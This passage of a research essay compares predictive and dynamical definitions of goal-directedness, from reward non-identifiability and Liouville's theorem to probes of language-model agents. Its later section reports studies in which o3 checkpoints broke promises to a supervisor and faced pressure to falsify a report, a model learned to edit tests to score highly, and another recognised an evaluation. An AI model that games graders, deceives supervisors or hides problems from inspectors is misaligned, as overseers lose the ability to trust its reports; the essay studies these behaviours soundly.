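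Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest pair doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Any pair must contain enough information to produce the policy. The last three pairs in the table contain the policy and very little else, so they are close to the shortest possible. The second pair is the first with two minus signs added, so it is almost exactly as simple as the first. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that similar results hold if the measure includes running time. Their results assume a reasonable programming language, and they note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

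They also argue that any pair people would find sensible for a human being is much more complicated than the trivial ones. It would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, because a complicated pair could still be the shortest way to write down the person's policy. "Search for moves that lead to checkmate" is probably far shorter than any list of a chess program's moves. The trivial pairs would then have to contain that search too, and the sensible pair might be the simplest. But this reply doesn't rule out the pair with the opposite reward, which differs from the sensible pair only by two minus signs. In a language that describes goals as quantities to minimise, the sensible pair could be the one with the minus signs.

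If the only aim is prediction, it doesn't matter which pair is right. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to having general relativity and a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions, when physicists could use either. But someone who wants to help the walker needs to know which pair is right. Carrying it to cell 0 gives it what it wants if the first pair is right and what it most wants to avoid if the second is. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, the helper's loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function compatible with the behaviour.

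They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational or which rewards are likely, and that nobody can deduce these from observation. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions.

Looking inside the system may help an observer identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. Her decision procedure would show which, since it would estimate her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second. This works only if the observer already knows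 which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

### What further assumptions can fix

Fixing the planner removes only some of this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem for agents that choose better actions with higher probability, according to a known rule. Such an agent's behaviour determines its reward function only up to a *potential*, a number attached to each state. For example, suppose the walker gains an extra point for every move left and loses one for every move right. These points add up to 5 on any route from cell 5 to cell 0, so they give the walker no reason to change its route (ignoring any preference for getting points sooner). An observer therefore can't tell whether the walker values progress along the corridor or only arriving.

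Another result concerns choices between two options, which developers often use to learn what people want. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the log-odds of a choice equal

default + attention × difference in reward,

where the default is a habit or bias and attention is how much the person responds to the difference. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 80% of the time, which is log-odds of 1.39. They may like tea more by 1.39 units, with an attention of 1 and no default. They may like both equally and have a default of 1.39 in favour of tea. Or they may like coffee more by one unit and have a default of 2.39. A larger model or more choices of the same kind can't separate these explanations. If the observer assumes that there are no defaults, the person must like tea more, but by any amount, because attention can make up the difference.

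*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead proposes using cases where the rewards are known to learn how agents turn rewards into behaviour. This is sensible where such cases exist, but the observer still has to assume that the new agent plans the same way as the old ones, which may be false for a new kind of system.

### Choices behind a dynamical verdict

Someone who applies the dynamical definition has to decide where the system ends, which variables describe it, which perturbations count, how long to wait and how small a target set must be. They don't have to choose a prior or separate planners from rewards.

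Where the observer draws a system's boundary can change the behaviour it settles into. For example, a system made up of a boiler, a thermostat and a room converges on the temperature set on the dial. If the system also includes an occupant who turns the dial down to 16°C every night, it settles into a daily cycle instead.

The choice of variables can reverse a verdict. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint excludes billiard balls because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. But an observer who recorded only the balls' speeds would see them fall to zero from every starting state, and a nudge along the way would only delay this. Flint can't object that the balls stop in a different arrangement each time, because he lets a tree's target set include every full-grown shape. He could object that "all balls at rest" is too large a target, but he would then need a way to measure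 a target's size.

The relative size of the target set also depends on how the observer describes the state. Suppose a room can start anywhere between 0°C and 20°C, and the target set is the top degree of that range. If the state is one average temperature, the target set is 1/20 of the possibilities. If the state lists the temperatures of a thousand separate parcels of air, the target set is 1/20¹⁰⁰⁰ of the possibilities, because every parcel has to be in the right range. The thermostat accounts for only a single factor of 20 under either description, although the smaller target set makes it appear to achieve more. Mixing would bring the parcels to roughly the same temperature without the thermostat, which only determines what that temperature is.

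Even with fixed variables, an observer can measure the size of a set in different ways. The square-root program's basin looks wide on the number line but contains fewer than 2% of the numbers that a computer can represent.

No system withstands every perturbation, so the analyst must also choose which ones count. A thermostat is robust if the analyst counts only open windows, but fragile if cut wires count too.

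The two definitions differed most sharply on the coin-tossing walker, but that difference depends on how long the observer waits. From cell 5, the coin-tosser has only an 11% chance (112/1,024) of reaching cell 0 within ten steps, but a chance of over 99.99% within a thousand. With a limit of ten steps, the directed walker therefore pursues cell 0 under both definitions, and the coin-tosser doesn't under either.

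### Why a closed system has no attractors

Flint defines an optimizing system as physically closed. In classical physics, a closed system described in full detail can't converge on a smaller set of states.

A full description gives the position *q* and momentum *p* of every particle in each direction, which makes six numbers per particle. The space of all such descriptions is called *phase space*. The system moves through it according to Hamilton's equations,

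d*q*/d*t* = ∂*H*/∂*p* and d*p*/d*t* = −∂*H*/∂*q*,

where *H* is usually the total energy. Now take a region of phase space and follow every state in it. The rate at which the region's volume grows, in proportion to its size, depends on the sum over all coordinates of

∂/∂*q* (∂*H*/∂*p*) − ∂/∂*p* (∂*H*/∂*q*).

Each term is zero because the order of differentiation makes no difference. The region may stretch and twist, but its volume never changes, a result known as Liouville's theorem.

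Suppose that every state in a basin eventually enters a target set of finite volume and stays there. The starting states that are in the target set from time *T* onwards all fit inside it at time *T*. They take up the same volume then as they did at the start, so their starting volume can't be more than the target set's. As *T* increases, these states come to include the whole basin, so the basin can't be larger than the target set. Flint's definition requires it to be larger.

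The textbook chapter *Liouville's Theorem* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument for systems with a bounded phase space, such as a gas in a sealed room. ChaosBook's *Hamiltonian dynamics* quotes the mathematician John Guckenheimer on a related result, that equilibrium points in such systems are never asymptotically stable at a given energy. For example, the ball in the valley would roll back and forth forever without friction.

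A real ball stops because friction passes its energy to the atoms of the ball and the ground. The textbook chapter notes that friction often represents energy lost to parts of the system that a description leaves out. If the state is only the ball's position and velocity, the ball has an attractor at the bottom. If the state includes every atom, each starting point leaves a different pattern of vibrations, so no two starts lead to the same final state.

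A toy model has the same structure. A ball is in one of four cells and its surroundings are in one of four states, both numbered 0 to 3. At each step, the ball and its surroundings swap numbers. If the surroundings start in state 0, the ball moves to cell 0 from any cell, and the surroundings take the number of the cell it left. In the full description, the four possible starting states lead to four different final states. An observer who counts all states with the ball in the same cell as one state sees all four starts lead to the same result. Without this grouping, called *coarse-graining*, a closed system cannot have a target set smaller than its basin.

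At the next step of the toy model, the ball returns to where it started. Real closed systems do something similar, because Poincaré's recurrence theorem implies that almost every trajectory in a bounded phase space eventually comes back arbitrarily close to its starting point. If all the air in a sealed room began in one corner, it would gather there again, but only after an extremely long time. A dynamical verdict on a closed system therefore also needs a time limit, long enough for the system to settle but far shorter than the time it would take to return.

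Flint could drop the word "closed" and let heat leave the system, since an open system can have attractors. The analyst would then choose a boundary instead of a coarse-graining, but would still have to leave something out of the description.

Some coarse-grainings are better for prediction than others. The ball's position and velocity are enough to predict its later position and velocity, without any knowledge of the atoms. Most ways of grouping the atoms' states would be useless for this. If an analyst chooses variables because they predict well, the dynamical definition depends partly on what makes a good prediction.

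### Frames and agency

Abel and colleagues argue that no definition of agency can avoid choices like these. They give a separate argument for each of the four parts of a frame.

- For the boundary, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person holding a stick may be using it to feel the way, so that it acts as part of the body, or may simply be holding an object. Similarly, the random number generator in a learning program can count as part of the agent or part of its environment, and the choice can change which policy is best.
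- A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it might seem to be doing something, but the energy came from the ball. Identifying the source of an action in a causal model requires a choice of variables, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged about their own test.
- An observer can attribute some goal to anything, as with Dennett's lectern, and so needs a principle for dismissing goals such as a rock's goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
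- A policy that always gives the same action in the same state can count as adaptive, because its output changes with its input. It can also count as fixed, because the rule itself never changes.

These arguments establish only that two reasonable frames can disagree about some systems. Abel and colleagues present their case as purely philosophical, and they give no formal definition of a frame and no proof. They suggest that predictive or explanatory power might serve as a rule for choosing a frame. If it did, a predictive definition would both depend on a frame and provide a way to choose one.

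*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency (2026)* objects to boundaries that come from outside the system. If an external agent has to separate a system from its surroundings, something else has to do the same for that agent, and so on without end. This regress is a problem for the view that a system becomes an agent when another agent picks it out, but not for Abel and colleagues' main claim, because a system can have a property relative to a boundary even if nobody draws that boundary.

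### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no score for goal-directedness can be objective, partly because several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

Another reason is their *granularity problem*. A goal can be described by listing the propositions that would be true if the system achieved it. The problem is how an observer could distinguish that goal from one with an extra proposition. For example, a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. The walker may want to reach cell 0, or to reach cell 0 with the lights on.

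An experimenter can separate any two of these goals. If the walker stops halfway when someone turns off the lights, then the lights were part of its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that there will always be another proposition to test, but this is true of any measurement. A table has a length even though a tape measure can't distinguish 180 cm from 180.001 cm. The observer can report every goal that the evidence hasn't ruled out, just as we might give a length to the nearest centimetre. Granularity therefore makes an attribution incomplete, but it doesn't make it subjective.

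Under the dynamical definition, a system that always ends up in cell 0 also always ends up in "cell 0 or cell 1", so it has many target sets, but the analyst can narrow the choice by reporting the smallest. Whether that set requires the lights to be on depends on the range of starting states. It does if every run begins and ends with the lights on, but not if some runs begin in the dark and the walker still reaches cell 0. The smallest set can still include side effects, such as a bell that rings whenever the walker reaches cell 0.

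Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying agents in simulations, which they say avoids having to attribute mental states. This still requires a frame, because someone has to decide what to simulate, which disturbances to add and how long to run the simulation. They also accept that existing measures may be useful in practice if people state the assumptions behind them, a milder position than their paper's title suggests.

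### The comparison with velocity

Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but people don't treat it as subjective. The sleeping passenger is moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and anyone who says 150 is wrong. Similarly, given the walker's ten moves, two candidate goals and a separate context for each cell, the probability that it is an agent is 0.96, and an observer who gets 0.7 has miscalculated. This is a good reply to the argument that frame-dependence alone means there is no fact of the matter.

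The comparison with frames of reference in physics is weaker in two ways. A physicist can convert any speed along the train from one frame to the other by adding or subtracting 200, but no such rule turns 0.96 into 0.5, because the second observer would have to go back to the record of moves. People on the train and beside the track also predict the same collisions, whereas the two observers of the walker make different predictions. If someone puts the walker in cell 7 for the first time, the observer with one context gives a move to the left a probability of 11/12, and the observer with separate contexts gives it 1/2. The choice of contexts is therefore partly a guess about the walker, and it can be a bad one.

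The choices behind a dynamical verdict are like the choice of a reference frame in physics. "Does the coin-tosser usually arrive within ten steps?" and "Does it usually arrive within a thousand?" are different questions, so their answers don't conflict. Once an analyst has fixed the boundary, variables, perturbations, time limit and measure of size, the answer depends only on what the system would do, not on what anyone knows about it.

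The classifier's verdict can change in that way. If the observer with separate contexts learns that the walker follows the same rule in every cell, the probability of an agent falls from 0.96 to 0.5, although the walker and its moves are the same. MEG, by contrast, has no prior over devices, and its score depends on the policy, the environment and the variables the observer picks. In this respect, MEG is closer to Flint's definition than to the classifier, even though MEG and the classifier are both predictive.

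The definitions differ in another way even when every choice is fixed. MEG gives the same score to a goal and its opposite. The sign of β distinguishes them only if the observer assumes that the system is trying to get more of what it wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour can't establish this. Flint's definition doesn't need that assumption, and it gives cell 0 as the directed walker's target whichever planner and reward the walker has. But a helper can't learn from it whether the walker would want to be carried there.

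## What each definition predicts in situations not yet observed

The two observers of the walker disagreed about cell 7, where neither had seen it. Explanations that fit the same record equally well can lead to different predictions, and people usually attribute a goal to a system because they want to know what it will do next. An attributed goal gives a prediction wherever an observer can work out which action would serve it, while a target set gives one for every state inside the basin of attraction. In both cases, the observer has to justify extending the prediction to untested situations.

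### When an observer knows the goal but not the beliefs

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far behaviour in one environment can predict an agent's choices in another. They assume that the agent always takes the best action according to its own causal model of the world, and that the observer knows which outcome the agent wants. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every action in its training environment. The observer is therefore unsure only about what the agent believes, and the problem of separating planners from rewards doesn't arise.

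In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of every five patients in training, two have blood pressure at a certain level. A works for both of them and B for one. Each treatment works for one of the other three. The AI has learned these figures correctly.

Doctors now want to use the AI for people who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Nobody has seen how the other three patients in five would respond to either treatment at that level. In the worst case for A, A works for none of the three and B works for all of them. A then works for two patients in five and B for four, so A's advantage is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In the worst case for B, A works for all three and B for none, so B's advantage is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Since both figures are negative, the AI could prefer either treatment, so an observer can't rule out either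 choice.

In the world that Bellot and colleagues specify, treatment A would work for four in five patients on the new drug, and treatment B for one in five. But they also give a second causal model, in which A works for two in five and B for four in five. Both models fit the training results exactly. An AI that had learned the second model would make no mistakes in training, but would then give patients on the new drug the wrong treatment.

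The general condition has a simple form when the agent knows nothing else about the case in front of it. Let *z* be the new circumstance, and let *d*\* be the action that the observer hopes to rule out. The observer can do so if and only if some other action *d* satisfies

P(success and *z*, given *d*) + P(failure and *z*, given *d*\*) > 1,

where both probabilities come from the training environment. If the action doesn't affect how often *z* occurs, neither probability can be larger than the probability of *z*. The condition therefore fails unless *z* was present more than half of the time in training. For example, suppose that 90% of patients already had the new blood pressure, that 80% of all patients had it and recovered with A, and that 50% had it and did not recover with B. The sum is 1.3, so A is better by at least 0.3 whatever the AI believes about the remaining patients, and it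 will not choose B.

Weaker assumptions make the agent harder to predict. If the medical AI's probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.1, Bellot and colleagues estimate that the bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI pursues a proxy for health that is present in at least 90% of the cases where a treatment works, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the proxy is related to health, both bounds are −1, the lowest possible value. The bounds are also −1 if someone tells the AI that patients' blood pressure will be different but not how it will differ, in which case no amount of past behaviour can rule out any action.

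This is a serious limit on predictive definitions, because an observer can be completely right about what an agent wants and still be unable to predict what it will do. Attributing a goal can still help. When 90% of patients had the new blood pressure, the observer could not rule out B from the AI's past choices alone and had to assume that the AI wants its patients to recover. Dynamical definitions have the same problem. Including patients on the second drug in the basin requires knowing what the AI will do with them, and nobody has watched it treat any.

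### Two mice that differ at one door

MEG has another weakness as a guide to new situations. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores, for instance if different actions at the start lead them to spend their time in different places.

Suppose a mouse starts in front of two doors. Behind each door is a room where it chooses between left and right ten times, and each time there is cheese on one side. In the left room, the mouse would always go to the cheese. In the right room, it would move at random. A second mouse would behave the same way as the first in either room. The only difference between them is that the first mouse always takes the left door and the second always takes the right one.

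If each piece of cheese is worth one point, the rooms are equally valuable and the choice of door adds nothing to either score. The first mouse scores 10 × log 2, or 6.9, for its choices in the left room, and the second scores zero. With a thousand choices in each room, the scores would be 693 and zero. The first mouse's score doesn't depend on what it would do in the right room, because it never goes there.

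An observer who had watched only the first mouse would wrongly expect it to go for the cheese in the right room too. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from ones that predict behavior well only in familiar conditions. In this example, the intervention would be to carry the first mouse into the right room.

The dynamical definition already requires this experiment. If the proposed basin includes both rooms, a mouse has to get the cheese whichever room it starts in, and neither mouse does. This requirement is an advantage over MEG as a definition, but the analyst still has to put a mouse in the right room to find out whether it gets the cheese.

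### Counting returns after random disturbances

Most real systems have too many possible states to test them all. Traditional stability tests consider only very small disturbances. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, argue that such tests are too local for systems with several stable states, such as the brain, power grids and the Amazon rainforest. They instead propose *basin stability*, which is related to the volume of the basin of attraction.

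Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, define it as the probability that a system returns to its attractor after a random perturbation. To estimate it, an analyst chooses how likely each perturbation is and draws a sample. The analyst then simulates the system from each of the resulting states and counts how often it returns. If the true probability is *S* and there are *N* runs, the standard error is

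√(*S*(1 − *S*)/*N*).

When a probability of 0.9 is estimated from 1,000 runs, the standard error is about one percentage point. This error doesn't depend on how many variables the system has, so the method works for systems far too complicated to map.

Suppose the system returns in all 1,000 runs. If it failed 0.3% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. That may not be good enough for a system that people use a million times, since a rate just under 0.3% would mean nearly 3,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses, the analyst would need about three million runs without a failure.

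The result also applies only to perturbations drawn in the same way. Flint's square-root program reaches one of the two roots from nearly any starting estimate between −22.4 and 22.4, and diverges outside that range. An analyst who drew 1,000 estimates evenly between −10 and 10 would almost certainly see no failures, but one who drew them between −100 and 100 would see the program reach a root only about 22% of the time. A developer who tests a language model on 1,000 prompts has the same problem, because users may write kinds of prompts the developer didn't think of.

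An average over random perturbations can also hide a system's vulnerability to a small perturbation in a particular direction. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) instead measures the smallest perturbation that can push a system into an undesired state. Suppose the square-root program has settled on √2 and the user doesn't want −√2. An increase in the estimate must reach about 14.5 to make the program switch roots, but a decrease of slightly more than 1.41 is enough. The smaller the share of perturbations that cause a switch, the less often random sampling would find one, but someone trying to make the program fail would look for one deliberately.

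A system can also do damage before it returns. A delivery robot that always gets back to its route after a push would have perfect basin stability even if it sometimes knocked people over on the way. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues, 2016) extends the measure to account for what happens during the return, including how long it takes.

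The estimated probability of each outcome can be reliable even when individual runs are unpredictable. Schultz and colleagues simulated a driven pendulum that can settle into several different motions, with a fractal boundary between their basins. Rounding the numbers more coarsely changed where some runs ended up, but the estimated probability of each motion stayed about the same. The method failed for a mathematical system in which every point in a basin has pieces of the other basins arbitrarily close to it, and the estimates varied by up to 50% depending on the rounding.

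Sampling gives the dynamical definition an error rate, but only for situations like the ones in the sample. An attributed goal can predict behaviour in quite different situations, with no indication of how often the prediction will be wrong. If a system's equations are known, an analyst can sometimes prove where the basin ends instead of sampling it, but nobody has comparably simple equations for what a language model will do in the world.

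### A language model in rearranged grids

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests these predictions on GPT-OSS-20B. The model ran ten times in each of 300 random grids of different sizes and wall densities. The grids were then rotated or reflected, or the start was swapped with the goal. None of these changes, which keep the shortest route the same length, made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance.

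We would expect this result if the model is heading for the goal square, but not if it simply tends to move right and down. Swapping the start with the goal is also a small test of convergence, because the model has to reach a new place from a new starting point. The result is good evidence that the model has no favourite direction. It is much weaker evidence about what the model would do in an unfamiliar kind of task, because a rotated random grid is probably much like the other random grids.

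When the grid contained a key that opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The model's attraction to useless keys also affected its route. In another set of grids, with two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs in these grids, compared with 75.5% in identical grids without a key.

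In the earlier runs with a useless key, the model almost always reached the goal, so on the dynamical definition the key is a disturbance that the system withstands, whereas on the predictive definition the attraction to keys is part of what the model pursues. The paper conjectures that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it might also be drawn to other objects that are usually worth collecting. An observer who recorded only where the model ended up would have no reason to expect this.

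To look for the model's beliefs, the researchers also trained a *probe*, a small network that reads the contents of each square from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the grid. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Even in the largest grids, its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average. On the probe's maps, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the probe's map.

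Some of the model's mistakes may therefore be sensible moves based on an inaccurate internal map of the grid. Dennett would explain them in the same way, by attributing a false belief to the model, which MEG does not allow for. But the evidence for this explanation is limited. An inaccurate map makes some wrong moves look right by chance, and the real grid still predicted the model's moves better overall, at about 87%. When the researchers altered the activations, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, so it is unclear whether the model uses the information that the probe reads.

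Another probe was trained to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. Just before the model gave its answer, the probe got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It got the next five moves all right only 7.3% of the time at best, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. An observer with access to the activations would therefore have some warning of the model's next move, but little of the moves after it.

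### Reading tasks from a thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard tried to read goals from raw weights, without success. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups, with different artificial data for each task. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers could identify a network's task from its weights. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the type of classifier might explain the failure, but they argue that the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly.

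This experiment shows very little about large models. The networks sort points, so they have no environment to act on, no need to plan and nothing resembling a belief about where they are. Sorting points correctly is a goal only in the weak sense that applies to the face recogniser.

It is also unusually hard to tell from raw weights what a network has learned, because its hidden units can be reordered without changing its outputs. Ten units have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so two networks that do exactly the same thing can have weights that look unrelated. Probing was easier in the gridworld case because the probes used activations from a single model as it processed particular grids. Rajcic and Søgaard's networks could probably also be told apart by testing each one on points from both tasks and checking which it sorted correctly. There would then be a fact about which task a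 network had learned, even though the classifiers couldn't detect it.

Probes have found more in large models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5, whose activations distinguished training tasks that were easy to cheat on from those that were harder to cheat on. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the process that scores its work, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This is much better evidence about large models than a thousand small classifiers can provide, though it doesn't show that every goal is readable.

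### Ability, effort and persistence

A forecast also depends on why a system fell short in the past. A model that couldn't measure blocks accurately will probably do better if it is given their heights, while one that could have measured them but didn't might also underuse its abilities on the next task. Everitt and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing a model's performance with what its measured abilities would allow.

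Everitt and colleagues' scores are useful for prediction only if they carry over from one task to another, and to some extent they do. The eight models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks: measuring blocks, working out how to divide them into two equal towers, building the towers, and doing all three together. But all four tasks used three to five blocks in the same simulated world, and Everitt and colleagues say the measure would ideally be tested on hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

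Two of the tests resemble the dynamical definition. While the models built the towers, the simulation replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. No model did this task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness scores because they built about as well during the larger task as when they only had to build. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect when they only had to build, but did no better than the others on the larger task. Judged by convergence alone, these models would score about the same, but comparing their performance with their ability shows that some used more of that ability than others.

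In the other test, a model had to build a tower of fifteen blocks, which fell when it reached a certain height. The model could then give up or start again. The models that rebuilt more also tended to score higher on the main tasks, except for the three Gemini models. Only five models fit the pattern, so this is weak evidence that persistence and effort go together.

Persistence can also be misleading. Everitt and colleagues asked models only to estimate a block's height and counted how many measurements each took, since a more motivated model should take more. Some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same action, so they looked persistent even though they were no longer using the measurements. An experimenter could test for this by changing the block or making further measurements useless, and seeing whether the model stopped.

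A model with a low score may still have goals. Its developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and finish quickly, and taking few measurements would serve those goals. Predicting what such a model would do without a prompt would require knowing about these other goals too.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, using an automated grader to score the models' outputs. A model trained this way could learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward. Both goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues call pursuing the second goal *reward-seeking*, and test for it by changing what the model believes.

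Researchers make two copies of a model and fine-tune each on about 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The documents describe only what each party prefers, so they give the model no examples of how an AI should respond. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If each copy tends to use the style that the grader prefers in its documents, the grader has more influence over the model than users do.

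The documents have to show the two parties' preferences conflicting, because in early experiments a model that learned only one party's preferences often inferred that the others shared them. Stating the preferences in the prompt doesn't work well either, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated such a conflict as a test and wrote its code in the users' preferred style.

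Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the results suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training had moved it towards users without fully reversing that preference. The method is therefore better at detecting a change in a model than at showing which party the model ultimately tries to please.

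They then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during reinforcement learning. None had received safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't complete the task without that tool. According to one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. According to the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task completed. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise.

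| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 times |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 times |

The late checkpoint also broke its promise in close to 87% of runs before any of this fine-tuning. The documents about a grader that rewards completion therefore barely changed its behaviour, while those about a grader that rewards honesty nearly stopped it from lying. The results were similar in a second task, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report.

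The late checkpoint might simply have been better at learning from the documents. Højmark and colleagues checked this by also setting users, leadership and EU law against one another. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's average influence over coding style grew during training, while the balance between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others, and it was observed in only one training run.

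The most useful result for prediction comes from models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks, where it learned to score highly by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues' documents did not mention this trick. On short tasks where a model could write either a loop or a more compact expression, the grader's preference moved the original model's choices by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the figure rose from 2 to 15.

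The hypothesis that the model wants to please its grader predicts a change in how it writes loops, which a rule such as "edit the test files" would not. This strongly supports predictive definitions, because the attributed goal connects two kinds of behaviour that otherwise have nothing in common. The experiment is also a real version of Dennett's thought experiment about the Müller-Lyer illusion, since the experimenters changed only what the model believed and the attributed goal predicted its response.

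An analyst using the dynamical definition could treat the fine-tuning as a perturbation and would find that the late checkpoint's promise-keeping doesn't persist after it. But the analyst would need a reason to disturb the model's beliefs about its grader, because interrupting its work or changing the programming problem would not have revealed that its behavior depends on those beliefs. The analyst would also have to choose the right variables. The copies of the cheating model converge on whatever they think the grader prefers, not on loops or compact expressions, so someone who recorded only the finished code would see no common target.

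The method also has limits. Fine-tuning produces a new model and may change more than the intended belief. Models sometimes fail to recall the documents during complicated tasks, which can make a model appear to ignore its grader. Future models may also detect that fine-tuning has altered their beliefs.

Højmark and colleagues' test also can't show why a model wants to please its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might be trying to avoid changes to some other goal. Both kinds of model would follow the grader's preferences while a grader was present. If the grader could no longer affect anything the model cared about, the second kind would have no reason to keep pleasing it. These experiments give no basis for predicting what it would do instead.

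## Which definition could support a guarantee of alignment

Developers can show that a model tries to please its grader without knowing what it will do when there is no grader, and an alignment guarantee would have to cover such cases. Whether either definition can support a guarantee depends on what "aligned" means in it, since people use the word in several ways.

### Four things a guarantee could promise

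Suppose a town puts an AI system in charge of its reservoir. The system opens and closes the gates, orders repairs and sends reports to the town's engineers. The engineers might want any of these guarantees:

- an *outcome guarantee*, that the water level will stay between 2 and 10 metres
- a *missing-goal guarantee*, that the system isn't trying to do some particular thing, such as hide leaks from the inspectors
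- an *intended-goal guarantee*, that the system is trying to supply the town with water, as the engineers meant it to
- a *correction guarantee*, that the system will let the engineers change its instructions or switch it off

An outcome guarantee fits the dynamical definition best, since "between 2 and 10 metres" is already a set of states. The system doesn't have to converge, because the water level could vary within that range forever. It doesn't need a goal either, as a concrete overflow channel can guarantee that the water never rises above 10 metres. The predictive definition reaches the same result less directly. The walker on the rotten floor made the best choice every time, but the floor still gave way on most attempts, so an engineer who has shown that the system has the goal of keeping the level in range must also show that it has the power and knowledge to do so.

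A missing-goal guarantee is easier to state in predictive terms. The engineers would have to show that no utility function rewarding hidden leaks predicts the system's behaviour better than chance. This is hard to prove, because a search for the best utility function can stop before finding it, as in CliffWorld. The proof is easy if the sensors send their readings straight to the inspectors and the system can't alter them. The system then can't affect whether the inspectors learn of a leak, so its MEG score for hiding leaks is zero whatever it does, even if it wants to hide them.

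*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions a sweeping version of this idea, in which an AI system must have no incentive to influence anything in the outside world. A reservoir controller that met this condition would have no reason to open a gate, so the engineers would have to apply the condition only to particular things, such as the inspectors' readings.

Under the dynamical definition, the guarantee would be that the town's reservoir doesn't reliably end up with leaks that nobody knows about. This rules out a system that hides leaks by accident, perhaps because its report form has no space for them. But it allows a system that keeps trying to hide leaks and keeps getting caught, even though that system would stop being safe if the town hired a worse inspector.

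Guaranteeing that a system has the intended goal is difficult under either definition. With the predictive definition, engineers can at least state the claim they want to prove, which is that the goal they meant is the one that best predicts the system. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same behaviour fits opposite goals if the assumed planner is strange enough. The engineers also have to write down what they meant. If they write "deliver as many litres as possible", the system might pump water through broken pipes. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure can match people's judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching it once a system optimises for that measure. Learning the right measure from people's behaviour is hard for the same reason as inferring the system's goal, because even unlimited data usually fits many reward functions.

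### How a Lyapunov function certifies a basin

The best argument for the dynamical definition is that it already has the form of a guarantee. Under this definition, a goal-directed system reaches a target set from every state in a basin, including states that nobody has tested. Mathematicians prove such claims using a method that Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892.

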